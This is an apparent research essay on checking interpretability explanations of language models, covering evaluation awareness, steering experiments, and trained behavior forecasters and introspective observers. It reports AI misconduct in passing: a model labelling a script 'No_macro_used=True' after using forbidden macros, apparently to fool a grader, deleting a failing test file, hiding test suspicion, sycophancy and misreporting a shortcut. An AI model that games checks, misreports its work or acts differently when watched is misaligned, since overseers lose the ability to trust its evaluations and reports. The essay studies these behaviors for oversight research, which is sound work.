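### Three ways to change a suspicion nobody can observe

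Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the belief researchers have tried hardest to confirm without ground truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, but they could change conditions that should make it more or less suspicious and check whether the NLA explanations changed accordingly.

For each transcript, they chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses and explained the activation at each one. A language-model grader then marked the explanations that referred to a test. If it marked at least one, they counted the model as aware of the test in that transcript. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97 percent. A separate grader looked for suspicions that the model stated openly.

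The first manipulation compared tests with real use. The share of transcripts classed as test-aware exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. The model voiced suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts only on the blackmail test. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports test-awareness rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1 percent on ordinary conversations with Claude.

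The 5 percent threshold rests on 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool. The grader marked two, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate of such false alarms could be from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so evaluations just above the threshold may not differ from ordinary use. The percentages are also hard to interpret because one explanation in fifty is enough to mark a transcript. If each token had the same independent 0.6 percent chance of a mention, 26 percent of transcripts would be marked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and treat the rates as useful only for comparisons.

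Next, they steered the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations as it runs. They computed the vector by subtracting the activations on a control prompt from those on a matched prompt stating that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, NLA-measured awareness rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. This held even on tests where the model never mentioned a suspicion, such as the MMLU and GPQA exam questions.

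Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a GPQA chemistry question with four lettered options became a message beginning "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab". Awareness was equal or lower on the rewritten version of every evaluation, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Every manipulation moved the measure in the expected direction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness. Šekrst and Geld accept only that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. They object that a state that tracked only artificial-looking prompts or a benchmark format would have produced the same results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this problem as a central concern for research on evaluation awareness.

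Some of the explanations that counted as showing awareness support the objection. The published examples include "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which are input claims about the kind of text the model was reading. A model could recognize a benchmark-style question without believing that it is being tested.

In the comparison with real use, one of the controls was real traffic that Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful or as an attempted jailbreak. Awareness was low on the controls, so alarming content alone doesn't seem to produce the effect. The comparison doesn't show whether an exam-like format does.

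Steering avoids the problem of format because it leaves the prompt's wording unchanged. But the added vector comes from a prompt that mentions testing, so a tool that reads activations should report testing once the vector is there. Such a report confirms that the NLA can read this content when it is present, but doesn't show that the content was a suspicion in the runs without steering. The vector that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added may also represent their prompt's wording as much as the general idea of being evaluated. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that vectors built from two different wordings of that idea were much less alike than vectors built from one wording and different examples.

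### A forecast that could separate suspicion from format

To separate the two readings, researchers need genuine requests that look like tests and tests that look like natural requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such a set for probes on Llama 3.1 8B. Devbunova trained a probe for evaluation awareness in the usual way, by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary chats, then tested it on ordinary users' requests rewritten as multiple-choice or word problems. The probe labelled 94.5 percent of them as evaluations. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout.

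When the training data included all four combinations of format and purpose, the error rate on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2 percent. Devbunova takes this as a sign that the model represents the purpose of a prompt. But the conversational "evaluation" prompts all came from a single dataset of dialogues, so the probe may have learned to recognize that dataset instead.

These were probes, and NLAs may not share their weakness. The design still shows how to turn the disagreement into a forecast. Researchers would first need a behavior that depends on whether the model thinks it is in a test. Imagine that a model refuses the lock question 90 percent of the time when told that it is being tested, and 40 percent of the time when told that the user is real. They could then write two new versions of the question:

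| Version of the lock question | Forecast if the explanations report suspicion | Forecast if the explanations report format |
|---|---|---|
| Laid out as a numbered exam item, from an apprentice locksmith who describes the actual job | 40% refusals | 90% refusals |
| A casual message whose signature shows that the sender works for a company that tests chatbots | 90% refusals | 40% refusals |

The predictor reads only the explanations, and forecasts a 90 percent refusal rate whenever they mention a test. If the model bases its refusals on the evidence about who is asking, it should refuse about 40 percent of the exam-style requests and 90 percent of the casual ones. In that case, the forecasts will be right only if the explanations report suspicion. In the original evaluations, both readings led to the same forecast.

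The experiment also might not settle the question. If the model refused 90 percent of the exam-style requests, it might have suspected a test despite the evidence, or the format might have caused the refusals directly. Even if the result came out as expected, the verbalizer might have detected only the company in the signature and inferred the rest itself. To rule that out, researchers would have to keep the text the same and change the model, as in the proposal to train two copies that treat exam questions differently.

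### Steering with an edited explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested two cognition claims by changing them. If an explanation describes a state that affects the output, then editing the explanation and moving the activation to match should change the output in a predictable way. For the couplet about the carrot, they did this as follows:

1. Take the NLA's explanation at the end of the first line and change everything related to the rabbit: "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
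2. Have the reconstructor turn both the original text $z$ and the edited text $z'$ into activations, and subtract one from the other: $\Delta = R(z') - R(z)$.
3. Add this difference to the model's real activation $h$ at that token, with a strength $\alpha$, and let the model write the second line:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

The forecast is that the rhyme will change from "rabbit" to "mouse". When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the results were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier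 research had located the planning.

On the weaker reading, the difference vector encodes the word "mouse", and adding it makes the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not the model had a plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. One could test it by adding the vector at a token where no rhyme is coming. If the model still writes "mouse", the vector is promoting the word rather than replacing a plan.

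Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' other edit avoids this weakness because the edited word is not the forecast output. In the experiment where the system prompt rewards even numbers and the user asks for an odd one, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations of one token, the bracket that closes the reward formula. They averaged the resulting vectors from five explanations and added the average at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and it always answered with a number. They take this as evidence that the explanation captures the model's belief about its situation, and that the choice of number follows from that belief.

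On Šekrst and Geld's weaker reading, the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The result shows that the state affects the model's choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward a particular output.

A simpler possibility is that the vector only weakened the model's representation of the reward formula. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number, as the user asked, so weakening it would also produce more odd numbers. A random vector doesn't control for this. A better test would change the explanation to "multiples of ten are rewarded". An answer of 30 or 70 would then mean the edit had changed what the model treats as rewarded, while 37 would mean it had only removed the old reward. The experiment is also fragile, since the share of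 even answers depends heavily on the size of the reward in the formula, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the behavior doesn't seem to replicate on Claude's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld propose making such edits a routine check. If editing a claim about what a state does doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim, and researchers should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim implies. The check is sensible and takes fairly little work, but their own objections to the reward experiment apply to it. A claim would pass whenever the steered behavior fit it, even if the behavior fit other descriptions equally well.

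### What a failed forecast can mean

A wrong forecast is no more conclusive than a correct one. If the explanation mentions a suspicion but the model acts as if it had none, the explanation may be a confabulation. It may also be true but based on activations from the wrong place, or describe a belief that didn't affect the action.

Confabulation is common enough to be the natural first guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text, and they found that even false ones were usually related to the topic. They also explained the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recurred across tokens were more likely to be true, so they give more weight to repeated claims. That is reasonable for claims about the text, but repetition is weaker support for a claimed suspicion, because neighboring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer may draw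 the same mistaken inference from each.

Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the error rate on checkable claims and treating it as a lower bound on the error rate for claims about the model's processing. As they partly concede, this may assume too much, because a verbalizer's confabulation rate may differ between the two kinds of claim.

In the blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion openly more often than the NLA detected it, partly because the researchers explained only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand. If a suspicion takes up 1 percent of a response, a random sample of 50 tokens misses it entirely about 60 percent of the time. But the explanations of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it either, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't explain why. A predictor who assumed the model suspected nothing because the explanations didn't mention suspicion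 would have been wrong, even though the model stated its suspicion in the transcript.

The choice of layer can matter just as much. For the model trained to seek high scores from reward models, explanations from an NLA that read a layer just before the middle mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes named the invented study that described them. Explanations from NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits but never the reward models. An auditor with only the later layer might have concluded that the model had many quirks but no common motive.

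A model can also hold a belief that doesn't affect its behavior. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test in which the model plays a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace and a user asks it to buy weapons-grade uranium. NLA explanations at the start of the model's turns describe a safety evaluation. The model refuses, and its reasoning is about the danger of nuclear proliferation. It would presumably refuse in a real conversation too, so a forecast, based on the explanation, that it would comply if the test looked real would probably be wrong, even if the model did suspect a test.

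To measure such effects, Anthropic steered an early version of the model away from evaluation awareness. Cooperation with misuse rose modestly, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The model also didn't behave obviously better or worse in the scenarios with the most unspoken awareness. So for most of these behaviors, "the model thinks this is a test" would have been a poor basis for a forecast, whether or not it was true.

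Even the rise in misuse has two explanations. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the system card for that earlier model, in which Anthropic reported the same pattern. The model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching, which would make it more willing to help with misuse in real use. Or asking itself whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, and it would ask this with real users too. In both explanations the model considers whether it is in a test, but what it is trying to do differs. Mowshowitz says this should not be very hard to test. One could compare requests that are equally harmful and equally natural, some of which suggest that Anthropic will review the reply. If the model refuses those more often, being watched affects its behavior.

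### A motive read off after the act

In the Mythos Preview case, the model used macros although the task forbade them, and put an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. Anthropic applied the NLA to the tokens of that variable. One explanation included the phrase "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", and another included "signaling the script avoids certain tools, given the anti-macro task framing". Anthropic concludes that the model was reasoning about a grader without mentioning one, but notes that it did not test whether this reasoning affected the output.

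The model had written the variable's name before these readings were taken. A verbalizer that recovered the name and the ban on macros could guess a motive from them, as any suspicious reader would. People can do something similar when explaining their own choices. In experiments that Šekrst and Geld describe, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, researchers secretly swapped the photographs, and many participants then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers could tell that these reasons were wrong only because they had a record of the original choice, and nobody has such a record of why Mythos Preview wrote the variable.

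A forecast can partly make up for this. The explanation that the variable was meant to fool an automatic grader has at least two competitors. The model may tend to label its scripts with the instructions it has received, or it may have thought that its method didn't count as a macro. These motives lead to different forecasts when the task changes:

| Why the model adds the variable | The task adds that no program will check the script and an engineer will read every line | The task adds that the model's method counts as a macro |
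|---|---|---|
| To fool an automatic grader | Variable mostly disappears | Macro and variable both stay |
| To label the script with its instructions | Variable stays | Variable stays |
| Because it thinks it has used no macro | Variable stays | Model changes its method or drops the variable |

The researchers would read the activations just before the script begins, write down a forecast for each changed task, and then sample perhaps thirty scripts per version. For comparison, a language model that had read only the task would make its own forecasts. If the variable disappeared when there was no automatic grader to fool, but remained when the task only clarified what counts as a macro, the claim about deception would have passed a test it could have failed. If the variable remained even without a grader, that would be weaker evidence against deception than its disappearance would be for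 it, because the model might not have believed the new sentence about the engineer.

Another case from the same system card suits this kind of test better because one of the readings comes from before the act. Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, and it deleted that test's file, writing in its reasoning that the file was a "redundant old version". While it was still weighing the deletion, an NLA explanation included "grading prioritizes the new file". The system prompt stated that most of the reward came from the failing tests, so the explanation may only restate the prompt. Researchers could make two separate edits to the prompt, one rewarding old and new tests equally and the other stating that the old file is still in use. If the model deletes the file because of how it expects to be graded, equal rewards should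 reduce the deletions even when the file still looks redundant. If its written reason is the real one, stating that the file is in use should reduce them even when the reward stays the same.

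## What changes when a model is trained to predict behavior?

Training rewarded the NLAs for good reconstruction, not for predicting behavior. Several groups now train models to predict behavior directly. They compare each prediction with what the target model does, and training makes correct predictions more likely. This usually improves the predictions, but it makes a good prediction weaker evidence that any explanation attached to it is true.

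Suppose we train a tool for explaining activations by rewarding it whenever it correctly predicts a refusal. It may learn that chatbots tend to refuse requests to bypass locks. If it then writes "The model thinks this request is a test and will decline", the reward depends only on "will decline", so training won't correct the claim about the test. Such training also makes good forecasts more common when the claims are false, so a good forecast is weaker evidence that the claims are true. With invented numbers, an untrained tool might forecast well 80 percent of the time when its claims are true and 50 percent when they are false, so a good forecast multiplies the odds that the claims are true by 1.6. If training raises these rates to 85 and 80 percent, a good forecast multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

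Behaviors of a kind absent from training make a better test than new prompts of the same kind, where a habit such as refusing questions about locks still holds. They can expose large failures. An introspection adapter is a small add-on, trained on many models with known behaviors, that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behavior. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried one on seven behaviors implanted in Qwen3-14B. Its rate of correct reports ranged from 100 percent for some behaviors to zero for others. On the behaviors it missed entirely, it described a wrong behavior more than 95 percent of the time.

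### A decoder that reads only activations

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about training on checkable outcomes. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, they argue that an assistant's success at such a task shows that it has learned something true about the model's internals. This is plausible for one of their examples, an assistant trained to choose which neurons to switch off, but less so for forecasting, where an assistant may succeed just by knowing how chatbots usually behave.

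Their own system has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the activation $a$ at each token from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scores it against a dictionary of 32,768 learned concepts. It keeps the 16 highest scores, sets the rest to zero and turns the result back into a vector:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder, a copy of Llama with a small trained add-on, uses these vectors to answer a question without access to the text or the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question. Researchers can therefore trace an answer to a short list of concepts and read the label that a separate automated procedure gave each one.

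Training began with 72 million tokens of web text. Llama processed 32 tokens of a passage, the encoder received the activations from the last 16, and the decoder predicted the next 16 tokens. The target was the original text, so this stage trained the decoder to predict web text rather than Llama's behavior. Training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions instead worked slightly less well. The decoder then learned to answer questions about Llama's assumptions about a user, such as whether they are married.

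Huang and colleagues trained a decoder on 78 user attributes and held out gender and age. On those two, the decoder was about as accurate as a LatentQA verbalizer that received the full activations. In one example, the system prompt states that the user is a woman, and the decoder gets only the activations from the user's question about brain fog. A correct answer shows that those activations contained information about the user's gender, but anyone who read the whole prompt would also know it.

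The researchers also tried the decoder on tasks unlike its training. In one, they hid 50 harmful requests in three kinds of jailbreak prompt and kept the cases where Llama complied. They gave the decoder the prompt's activations and asked what the assistant was thinking about. When the prompt presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder's answer named the harmful action 50 percent of the time, while every other method, including asking Llama, scored below 30 percent. But the prompt contains the action, so an answer such as "building a bomb" may only restate it. The set also contains no failed jailbreaks, so the test can't show whether the decoder distinguishes prompts Llama will comply with from prompts it will refuse.

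Another task has the same weakness. Llama could find a very large prime number only by using a "top-secret shortcut" in the prompt. When asked, it usually claimed it had used its own clever method, while the decoder often mentioned the shortcut. Since the shortcut had worked in every case, a decoder that answered "yes" whenever it detected the shortcut would have scored perfectly.

The best evidence that the decoder reads Llama's internal state comes from a test in which the user's message was always "Hi." The researchers added a vector for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to Llama's activations. The decoder named the concept much more often than either the LatentQA verbalizer or Llama itself, although it had not been trained on altered activations. It could not have gotten the answer from the prompt or from general knowledge of chatbots. The result doesn't show that the decoder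 can read beliefs or intentions, because a vector made from a paragraph about oceans may represent only a topic.

The decoder's answers also describe motives. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cite the user's safety. But when the decoder was asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, its answers cited legal liability about half the time. For 48 of 50 prompts, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues treat the label as independent evidence because a different procedure produced it. But the decoder's answer depends on those same concepts, and the label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept could be active on many harmless prompts. A better test would be to predict Llama's behavior from the decoder's answer. If concern about liability contributes to Llama's refusals,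 a system prompt stating that nobody can be held liable for its answers should make it refuse less often.

The evidence is stronger for a claim about arithmetic. When Llama wrongly stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, about 30 percent of the decoder's answers mentioned dates or times. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects this error, so an intervention also supports the explanation.

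### Forecasts without explanations

A system trained to forecast a model's behavior doesn't have to explain it. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained models that read a prompt and one complete response to it, including the written reasoning and the answer, and output only numbers. One type estimates how likely the target model is to give the same answer if it runs again. The other estimates how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer. The correct values come from running the target model ten times on each version of the prompt.

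The forecasters start as copies of the target, mainly OLMo-3-7B-Think, and training updates all their weights. They aren't given recorded activations, but because they start as copies of the target, they can compute similar ones from the text. On three datasets, one each of math problems, factual claims and logic puzzles, they forecast better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same responses, with less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computation. They needed up to 600 more training steps on a new dataset before they worked on it, so some of what they had learned was probably specific to the original datasets.

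This comparison doesn't show that access to internals helped, because the forecasters were trained on the task while GPT-5.4 and Opus were not. The forecasters did worse when they started from randomized weights, but randomizing the weights also destroys a model's knowledge of language. Starting from a different trained model of similar size would be a better control. Researchers who train a tool on forecasts should therefore compare it with a text reader trained on the same forecasts, since an untrained reader may miss patterns it could learn through training.

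Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments in a similar way. They showed a model its own transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its behavior, then trained it to answer "yes" or "no" correctly. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims about such edits, which Opus had investigated. To check that the training didn't depend on a stronger investigator, they also had the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B investigate itself and trained it on 40,368 claims.

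They then tested both models on planted hints, which neither had been specifically trained to judge. In some prompts, users gave an opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. In others, an exam question came with a cue, such as a professor's supposed answer. The models had to say whether removing the hint would change their answer. The table shows how often they said yes, in percent.

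| Model answering | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Exam cue mattered | Exam cue didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82 | 9 | 83 | 53 |
| Opus 4.8, reading Qwen3-8B's transcripts | 67 | 12 | 75 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11 | 0 | 45 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8, reading Qwen3.5-397B's transcripts | 32 | 3 | 62 | 3 |

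Training clearly transferred to the hints, and Qwen3-8B beat Opus on the users' opinions. The question had the same form as in training, so this shows transfer only to new material within a familiar task. On claims from held-out investigations, including some based on prompts from an automated safety-testing tool called PETRI, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus.

Training the models to explain their behavior in words worked less well. The researchers asked why a model had given its answer and counted the explanation as correct if it cited the hint when the hint had affected the answer and left it out otherwise. The larger model's accuracy rose from 59 to 68 percent, compared with 64 percent for Opus, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. After training, Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in 84 percent of the cases where that opinion had affected its answer and 82 percent of those where it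 hadn't, so it had learned to give that kind of explanation without learning when it was true.

The training target probably contributed to this, because the models learned to imitate the investigator's written report and no reward depended on whether the explanation helped anyone predict behavior. The hint prompts were also much shorter and simpler than the training conversations, which often had several plausible causes.

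### Is a model better at predicting itself?

If a model can draw on its own internal state, it should predict its own behavior better than another model can after the same training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this advantage privileged access in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. The earlier use of the term was stricter and required information that nobody could get by prompting the model.

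Researchers trained explainers on tens of thousands of examples and tested them on held-out ones. One task was to describe what makes an SAE feature active. The explainers trained only on features, but the researchers also had them describe full activations. In another task, the researchers replaced an activation in a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with one from a sentence about Rome, and the explainer had to predict whether and how the output would change. The third task, the only one that forecasts behavior on edited text, was to predict how a model's answer to an exam question would change if a hint were removed.

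*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) makes a similar comparison for misbehavior. The paper gives Qwen3.6-27B a new role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer reads the transcript and shares the assistant's weights, so it can also use the activations computed from that transcript. In half of its initial training, it saw a user's prompt and predicted facts about the assistant's response. In the other half, it had to identify a trait, such as talking like a pirate, that a hidden system prompt had given the assistant. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason about CHIVE-style edits and multiple-choice questions.

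The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of problem kept out of its training, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. As a control, they trained two larger models from other families on the same data about Qwen.

The table compares models predicting or explaining themselves with other models trained to do the same. Scores are comparable only within a row. The first four rows, from Li, Guo and colleagues, use a scale of 0 to 100, and the last row gives AUROC.

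| Task | What the explainer reads | Same model | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a held-out SAE feature | One vector | 76 | 70 |
| Describe a full activation | One vector | 50 | 21 |
| Predict the effect of replacing an activation | Text and one vector | 64 | 54 |
| Predict the answer without a hint | Text | 83 | 58 |
| Judge CHIVE claims (Karvonen and colleagues) | Transcript | No advantage | No advantage |
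| Detect misbehavior (*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*) | Transcript | 0.907 | 0.684 and 0.647 |

For the CHIVE row, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated this with claims about Llama. Both times, the other model predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why this differs from the result with hints, which came from the same pair of model families. Any advantage a model has in predicting itself may be fragile. Alternatively, because CHIVE's behaviors are so varied, both models may still be learning how the target generally behaves, and a benefit from internal access might appear only with more data.

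### Other sources of an advantage

A model may also be better at explaining itself because the explainer and the target represent information in the same format. Llama 3 8B, an earlier release, described Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B described itself, scoring 77 on features and 49 on activations. Since a closely related model shares the advantage, it isn't self-knowledge in the ordinary sense.

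Llama 3.1 70B uses longer vectors, so it needs a learned conversion to read the smaller model's activations. It scored 13 on full activations when it learned the conversion during training, but 34 when the researchers prepared the conversion beforehand. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that explainers do better when their activations resemble the target's. This makes a copy of the target model a practical choice for building a verbalizer, but much of the gap in the first two rows may come from the conversion.

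The 25-point gap in the hint task may have another source, because a copy of Qwen also shares Qwen's knowledge and mistakes. The copy can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, while Llama would have to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. The gap could therefore arise even if the copy had no access to the computation that produced the original answer. A useful control would be to show Llama how Qwen answers many similar questions without hints and see how much of the gap remains.

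The observer's lead over the two models from other families is larger, at more than 0.2, but harder to interpret. Those two models scored well below an outside monitor that read the transcripts without training on this data, which reached 0.828. The training may have suited them badly, or they may have been poor monitors to begin with. Either way, the gap between them and the observer overstates what access to internals adds. The observer leads the outside monitor by about 0.08, and that lead disappears when both reason before answering (0.823 for the observer and 0.822 for the monitor), though the researchers suspect that having to state a probability in words lowers the observer's score.

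Much of the observer's success may also come from reporting misbehavior more readily, rather than from having more information about it. Asking the ordinary assistant about its conduct gave an AUROC of 0.776. General honesty training, which did not include predicting the assistant's behavior, raised this to 0.864, about two thirds of the way to the observer's score.

The training data point to a similar conclusion. An observer trained only to identify hidden traits scored 0.890, close to the 0.904 for one trained on the equal mix. In that task, the observer reads a response without the system prompt that caused it, so it has to infer the trait from the text. It could still use its shared weights to make that inference, but it wasn't learning to report the state that produced the response.

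*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* acknowledges that the observer may only have learned to model the assistant's behavior. The paper suggests experiments that directly change internal states, as Huang and colleagues did with the message "Hi." One could alter the assistant's activations to change its next reply, without changing the preceding text, and ask the observer to predict that reply. If the observer's predictions followed the change, while those of an observer given only the text did not, that would be evidence of access to the assistant's state. Better predictions of ordinary behavior can't provide this evidence, because shared knowledge and habits would also produce them.

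Training can also change the model that the forecasts are about. After the observer's training, asking the assistant directly gave an AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776, even though the researchers had used additional training to keep the assistant's behavior close to the original. The outside monitor improved only from 0.828 to 0.848, so a change in what the assistant writes probably explains only part of the larger gain. The assistant may have learned to report on itself from the observer's training. Karvonen and colleagues limited such changes in one version of Qwen3-8B by penalizing departures from the original model's outputs, but that version's forecasts were no better.

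The evaluations of the observer also score only yes-or-no judgments. An observer might correctly flag a sycophantic answer and add that the assistant "knew the user was wrong", and its AUROC would be the same even if that added claim were false. Researchers could test the claim by asking the assistant the same question many times without the user's opinion. The claim would have some support if the assistant usually gave the answer it had abandoned in response to the user, but if its answers were evenly split, it may have had no firm view and simply adopted the user's.
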